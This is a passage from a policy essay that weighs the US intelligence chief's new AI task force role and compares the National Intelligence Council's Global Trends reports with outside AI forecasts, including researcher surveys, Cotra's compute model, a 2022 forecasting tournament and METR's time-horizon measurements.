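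This would also address Buchanan's complaint about scattered information. Congress created the National Counterterrorism Center for much the same reason, after the 9/11 Commission proposed a body to work across "the foreign-domestic divide". But that centre had its own analysts and a law defining what information it could see. The task force is a committee of busy officials, and Clayton's National Intelligence Council has lost many of its staff. Clayton could receive both foreign and domestic information without any analyst having the time or permission to combine it.

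Intelligence agencies may not be permitted to receive everything the task force learns about an American company, because Executive Order 12333 still applies when that information passes to them. The company could solve this by consenting, but it might be less frank if it knew that its answers would go to the CIA. It also has reason to be cautious because the FTC's chairman is in the group, so reporting an alarming test result would mean telling a regulator that can take it to court.

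The stronger objection is that Clayton now has a policy to defend. He told the Wall Street Journal that the president wanted a group to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that the interests of Americans come first. The journalist DiMolfetta observed that the intelligence chief will now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. If the council's analysts concluded that the voluntary accord was failing, or that the race with China was making an accident more likely, they would be criticising the programme of a director who can dismiss the council's members.

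Analysts would not need an order to feel this pressure. They could leave the awkward judgment out, or word it so vaguely that nobody would object. The timing makes this more likely. If the next annual threat assessment comes out in March, as the last one did, analysts will be finishing its pages on AI just after Clayton's task force has told the president what to do about it.

William Casey, Director of Central Intelligence from 1981 to 1987, is a discouraging precedent. He sat in Reagan's cabinet and was deeply involved in policy towards Nicaragua and Iran. George Shultz, the secretary of state, came to doubt the objectivity of the intelligence he was receiving, and told Congress in 1987 that the people who produce intelligence should be separate from those who make policy. Shultz was one of Casey's rivals, but his doubts mattered because he was also one of the most important readers of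 the CIA's work.

Some mixing of the two jobs can be useful. In Britain, policy officials sit with the heads of the intelligence agencies on the Joint Intelligence Committee, which helps keep its assessments relevant. But after the committee misjudged Iraq's weapons, an official review in 2004 recommended that its chairman be someone "demonstrably beyond influence". A chairman who reports to the president and the White House chief of staff could hardly meet that standard.

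The large new job could also leave Clayton less time to manage the intelligence agencies. The 9/11 Commission found that the old Director of Central Intelligence had "too many jobs": running the CIA, managing the other agencies and advising the president. Management of the agencies usually suffered. Congress created Clayton's post to ease this problem. In August, just over a month before the president added the new job, the House Intelligence Committee reaffirmed that decision and said that managing the agencies should remain the director's primary mission.

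The double role probably makes Clayton better informed but what he publishes less trustworthy. The government could reduce the damage by dividing the work. The National Intelligence Council would estimate what AI is likely to be able to do and by when, include the agencies' dissents beside the main judgment, and finish before the task force settled its recommendations. Someone other than Clayton would approve the estimate for publication. The task force's report is due in about two months and the council is short of analysts, so there is little time to do this properly for the first report.

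## What forecasters outside the intelligence agencies said about AI

If the intelligence agencies' norms explain why *Global Trends* said so little about transformative AI, forecasters who worked without those norms should have done better. AI researchers who answer a survey don't have to agree on wording with multiple agencies, and the survey's designers ask them directly for dates and probabilities. Several groups made such forecasts within a year or two of a *Global Trends* edition, so their expectations can be compared with the NIC's for the same period.

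### AI researchers' expectations from 2006 to 2019

In 2006 AI researchers met at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the conference that launched their field. The organisers asked them when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) later published the answers. Of 123 people, 50 thought it would take more than 50 years, another 50 thought it would never happen, and only nine expected it within 25 years.

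The NIC's technology study, which came out two years later and looked ahead to 2025, left AI off its list of six disruptive technologies. Most people at the Dartmouth conference would have seen nothing wrong with the list. Even enthusiasts expected human-level abilities to arrive after 2025. At a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, 21 participants answered a questionnaire. They typically gave 2040 as the date by which a machine would have an even chance of passing as human in conversation, and 2045 as the date for an even chance of one doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

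The philosophers Müller and Bostrom ran a survey between November 2012 and May 2013, around the time the NIC published its 2012 edition. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, which would almost certainly count as transformative AI. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such a machine. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, and their median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

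The 2012 edition of *Global Trends* looked ahead to 2030. The survey did not ask about that year, but 2030 is eight years into the 18 between the first two medians, so a straight line between them gives

10 + (8/18) × 40 ≈ 28 percent.

A cautious official would have lowered this figure. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom had hosted, and most people who attend such conferences think general AI is worth trying to build. Only 29 replies came from the 100 most cited authors in AI, and the same calculation for them gives about 19 percent. The medians also exclude anyone who answered "never", as seven people did for the 50 percent mark. Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions about AI tend to fall about 25 years away, no matter when they are made.

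The respondents were less sure how such a machine would come about. When asked which kinds of research would contribute most, 48 percent chose cognitive science and 40 percent chose neural networks, the approach behind today's AI. The survey began weeks after a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin.

The closest match for the 2017 edition is a survey from May and June 2016, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Grace's team wrote to all 1,634 researchers they could reach who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. This was a better sample than Müller and Bostrom's because Grace's team chose people for their publications and did not mention the subject in the invitation. The threshold was also higher, since unaided machines had to accomplish "every task better and more cheaply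 than human workers".

On average, the respondents gave a 10 percent chance of this by 2025 and a 50 percent chance by 2061. The 2017 edition of *Global Trends* looked ahead to 2035, and a straight line between those two estimates gives about a 21 percent chance by that year.

Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers a slightly different question, about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The two questions are logically much the same, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. But these researchers gave a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 50 percent chance within 122 years, which implies just under 10 percent before 2035. Changing the wording therefore halved the probability within the NIC's horizon. Answers also varied by where researchers had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia gave even odds of machines doing every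 task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

It now seems that the researchers were also badly wrong about the order in which machines would take over human work. They expected a machine to be able to drive a truck in 10 to 13 years, depending on the region where they had studied, and to do an AI researcher's job in 80 to 124 years. The NIC's contractors had made a similar assumption in 2008, when they thought of AI mainly as a component of robots.

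Researchers' views had changed little by late 2019. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found that machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, meaning machines able to do all or nearly all the tasks people can do. Respondents contacted for the first time held views similar to those in the 2016 survey. An NIC official who consulted these researchers while planning the 2021 edition would have heard a median date two decades beyond the report's horizon.

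### A forecast from computing power

In September 2020, six months before the NIC finished its 2021 edition, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy released a forecast based on the cost of computation rather than a poll. She tried to calculate when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative AI system.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the training might need, by comparing it with processes in nature. One comparison is with all the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, and another with everything animal brains did over the course of evolution.
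2. Estimate how much computation developers will be able to use each year, given falling prices, growing budgets and more efficient algorithms.
3. Find the year in which the supply reaches the need, and weight the results for the different comparisons.

The first step is extremely uncertain. The estimates ran from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² calculations, according to a review of AI forecasts by the research group Epoch AI. But supply was growing exponentially, so even a gap this wide corresponds to only a few decades. Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the original median as roughly 2050, and she had put the probability before 2036 at about 15 percent. A straight line between these points gives about 25 percent by 2040, where the NIC's horizon ended. When Cotra announced the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

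Other careful methods gave lower figures. Tom Davidson, whose work Epoch AI also reviewed, ignored the details of the technology and treated each year of AI research since 1956 as a failed trial. Under the simplest rule for such cases, devised by the mathematician Laplace, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials after *n* failures is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). With 64 failures by 2020, the chance of success in the next 20 years is 20/85, or about 24 percent. But Laplace's rule assumes that the first year of research had a 50 percent chance of success, which is absurd for AI. Davidson used more realistic assumptions and got about 9 percent by 2040.

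The next table lists the outside forecasts alongside the editions of *Global Trends*. The percentages for 2030, 2035 and 2040 come from the straight lines described above.

| *Global Trends* edition and end date | Outside forecast | Date of even odds | Chance before the end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, to 2025 | Dartmouth conference, 2006 | Over 50 years away or never, for most | Nine of 123 people expected it by 2031 |
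| 2012, to 2030 | Müller and Bostrom | 2040 | About 28%; 19% among the most cited |
| 2017, to 2035 | Grace and colleagues | 2061 for all tasks | About 21%; under 10% for all occupations |
| 2021, to 2040 | Cotra | About 2050 | About 25% |

These groups asked about different things, so the table does not show a trend in opinion. No one can score the last three rows yet because their end dates have not passed. A forecast of a 10 percent chance by 2022 or 2025 was not wrong just because no such machine had appeared by then.

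### How one growth rate moved the date by 20 years

Cotra's median already looks too late to most people who follow AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, which had reviewed the original report, says current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s and attributes the error mostly to one number.

Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. But she assumed that better algorithms would make each calculation about 30 percent more useful every year, and the actual figure was nearer 200 percent. She also made a smaller error about the length of training runs. As a result, her inputs implied that effective computation, which counts both the quantity of computing and how efficiently developers use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

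If transformative AI needed a trillion times more effective computation than developers had in 2020, they would reach that level in about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, or about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress largely on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because nobody had trained such a system yet, so researchers could improve its training only indirectly, whereas they could work directly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

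The academics who reviewed *Global Trends* for the NIC in 2012 had found the same tendency to underestimate rates of change. Cotra had no agencies to satisfy and no political appointee above her, and she gave explicit probabilities throughout, so forecasters outside intelligence agencies can clearly make this kind of error too.

Cotra had written down each growth rate, which made errors easier to find and let critics replace the rates one at a time as better data came in. When one critic put the measured rates into a later version of the model, the model's central date moved to 2030. Cotra had already made a large revision in 2022, when she brought her median forward to 2040 and gave a 35 percent chance by 2036.

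Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra for entering single values for uncertain quantities such as algorithmic progress, a criticism that would also apply to many official forecasts. If she had used a range for each quantity, her model would have given more weight to very early dates. Instead, it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

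### The tournament of 2022

The forecasting tournament that IARPA ran until 2015 showed that some people can estimate the probability of political events fairly well, at least over a few months. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried the same approach on longer-range questions, including several about AI. All participants had to state probabilities, so the results show how much doing so helped.

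According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in the tournament between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

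Four of those questions asked how well AI would do on difficult tests. Three were standard benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in which AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

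| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Someone who gives a yes-or-no event a 2.3 percent chance gets a Brier score of 1.91 when it happens, where 2 is the worst possible score. The experts' 8.6 percent would score 1.67, only slightly better. Both groups started from the evidence of mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

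All four results depended heavily on how quickly language models improved, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. The superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, but only if the results were independent. The experts' advantage over the superforecasters comes from the same single surprise about language models. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

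The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. A forecaster who responded to the AI results by predicting faster progress in every technology would therefore have been further off on hydrogen and carbon capture.

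Participants underestimated AI even when they stated probabilities, but anyone can see from those probabilities that the superforecasters missed by more than the experts, and on which tests. In 2021, an NIC analyst had nowhere in *Global Trends* to record a view on whether AI could soon do well at olympiad mathematics.

The tournament also weakens the case for Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal to use short-range forecasting skill to track long-range scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about catastrophic risks by 2100. An official therefore cannot choose whose 30-year forecast to adopt just by checking who was most accurate over the last three years. The questions that close in 2030 may be more helpful. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial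 general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

### A British defence series

The closest foreign equivalent to *Global Trends* is *Global Strategic Trends*, which the UK Ministry of Defence has produced since 2001 through its think tank at Shrivenham. Directive 203 does not apply to it, and its main readers are defence planners.

The 2010 edition looked ahead to 2040. Its leading trends were climate change, population growth, scarce resources, a revival of ideology and a shift of power from West to East. Neither AI nor any other technology was among them. The 2024 edition, which looks ahead to 2055, lists technology as one of six drivers of change. Over the same years, the NIC also came to treat technology as one large force among several.

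British authors also seem to have been reluctant to discuss their own country. In 2010 the military historian Hew Strachan told a parliamentary committee that the series covered what was likely to happen to the world, but that little of it dealt with what Britain was trying to do. Peter Hennessy, another historian, praised the work but complained that it was having no visible effect on that year's defence review.

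This is only modest evidence, because British officials read *Global Trends* and may have copied its approach. Still, another government with different rules produced a report with a similar structure. Perhaps any government office that writes about the whole world for security officials will treat technology as one subject among many and write for its own country.

### What foreign policy experts can do with AI

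The NIC built its 2021 scenarios on questions about global challenges and what states would do. A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that had done work for that edition, shows that people in the same field can put AI at the centre of their scenarios. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, draws on responses from more than 350 foreign policy leaders around the world. Each described 2035 by setting two sliders between zero and 100, one for how concentrated the ability to build the most advanced AI would be and the other for how coherent the rules for it would be. The sliders form a grid with a different world in each corner.

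The experts largely agreed about the coherence of the rules. More than 80 percent rated it below 50, and the median rating was 29. They split into two groups over how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI. About 46 percent expected two or three, and 54 percent expected dozens of states and other groups. Only 10 percent chose a position near the middle.

Because 54 percent of the experts expected many actors to have advanced AI in 2035 and 80 percent expected weak rules, at least 34 percent must have expected both. By the same reasoning, at least 26 percent must have expected weak rules and a few powerful developers. Unlike the NIC's five scenarios, these shares show officials which futures informed people take seriously, though they are not probabilities.

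The experts also said which events would change their estimates. More than 60 percent thought a government takeover of a leading AI laboratory, or a serious accident, would concentrate capabilities among fewer actors. More than 65 percent thought the release of a powerful open-source model would spread them more widely. Most leading laboratories are American, so the question about a takeover is partly about what the US government might do to an American company. The think tank could ask it without raising suspicions that an intelligence agency was spying at home.

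The capability slider measured who could build the most advanced AI, not what that AI could do. The survey called the frontier a moving target. An expert who expected AI in 2035 to run whole companies and one who expected slightly better chatbots could have chosen the same settings on both sliders. The survey therefore only partly fills the gap in the 2021 scenarios. It makes AI a driver, but still focuses mainly on which states and companies hold it, a question foreign policy experts are used to asking. The survey could easily have added a third slider for how much of a skilled professional's work AI could do.

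### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person takes. In March 2025 the longest time horizon on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

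If that rate held for another year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. In 2016 the average machine learning researcher thought AI was many decades away from being able to do a researcher's job.

AI progress is slower on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. One reason is that developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but poorly for choosing a research direction. Researchers need both kinds of ability, so an AI with a time horizon of several weeks would not necessarily be able to replace them.

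AI already seems to be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion.

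Five days later, a group of forecasters used this estimate to bring their dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. In August, the member who expected the fastest progress gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

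Their forecasts have also erred in the opposite direction from Cotra's. Some of them wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this figure to about 75 percent. Forecasters free of official norms can also overestimate the pace of progress, and the new date of 2027 depends heavily on one assessment whose evidence is mostly secret.

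### Which failures belong to the agencies

In the vocabulary of Directive 203, a chance of 21, 25 or 28 percent is "unlikely", and 9 or 19 percent is "very unlikely". Even if the NIC had ignored the customs described so far, asked AI researchers for a probability before each of its last three editions, and printed the answer, it would have told the president each time that AI able to do most human work was unlikely to arrive before the report's end date. The norms therefore cannot have suppressed a confident early forecast, because the field's own experts did not have one.

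The experts also made the agencies' other large errors. They underestimated how fast progress would compound, and they expected machines to replace drivers long before they replaced researchers. Giving the NIC's authors more freedom would not have corrected either error, and more contact with AI researchers in 2016 might have reinforced the second.

Unlike the outside forecasters, the agencies gave no probability. An official who read that transformative AI was unlikely, with a 25 percent chance by 2040, would have learned that it was well worth preparing for. The programme in the earlier example, which costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 20, breaks even at a probability of 5 percent. Every outside figure for the 2012, 2017 and 2021 editions is above that, including Davidson's 9 percent. Cotra's central date may prove 20 years too late, but an official relying on her forecast would still have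 funded the programme.

None of the four norms prevented the NIC from quoting a published survey instead of inventing its own number. It could have named its source, much as it quoted other outsiders, and readers would not have mistaken the result for the agencies' own forecast. The NIC's 2021 timeline of AI runs to 2060, the year by which Zhang and colleagues' respondents gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence. Yet the note beside artificial general intelligence gives neither a date nor odds. A likelier explanation than the norms is that the people who designed the report were mostly asking about states and did not look for a date.

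The NIC had some reason to keep its distance from outside forecasts of AI. A survey that draws heavily on people who want to build general AI is a poor basis for an official document, and little else was available in 2012. Bloggers and small forecasting groups can also move their predicted dates by a year or more within three months and lose few readers. If an intelligence agency did the same, officials would wonder whether it knew anything, and no government could rewrite its budget every quarter to keep up with the changes.

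Frequent revision is nonetheless one of the outsiders' advantages. Cotra changed her median by ten years after only two years, while the NIC would have had to wait for its 2025 edition, which never appeared. If time horizons kept doubling at the rate METR currently measures, they would grow about ten-thousandfold in the four years between NIC editions. Four years is too long to extend any trend with confidence, but even half as many doublings would take AI from 27-hour tasks to tasks of about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.
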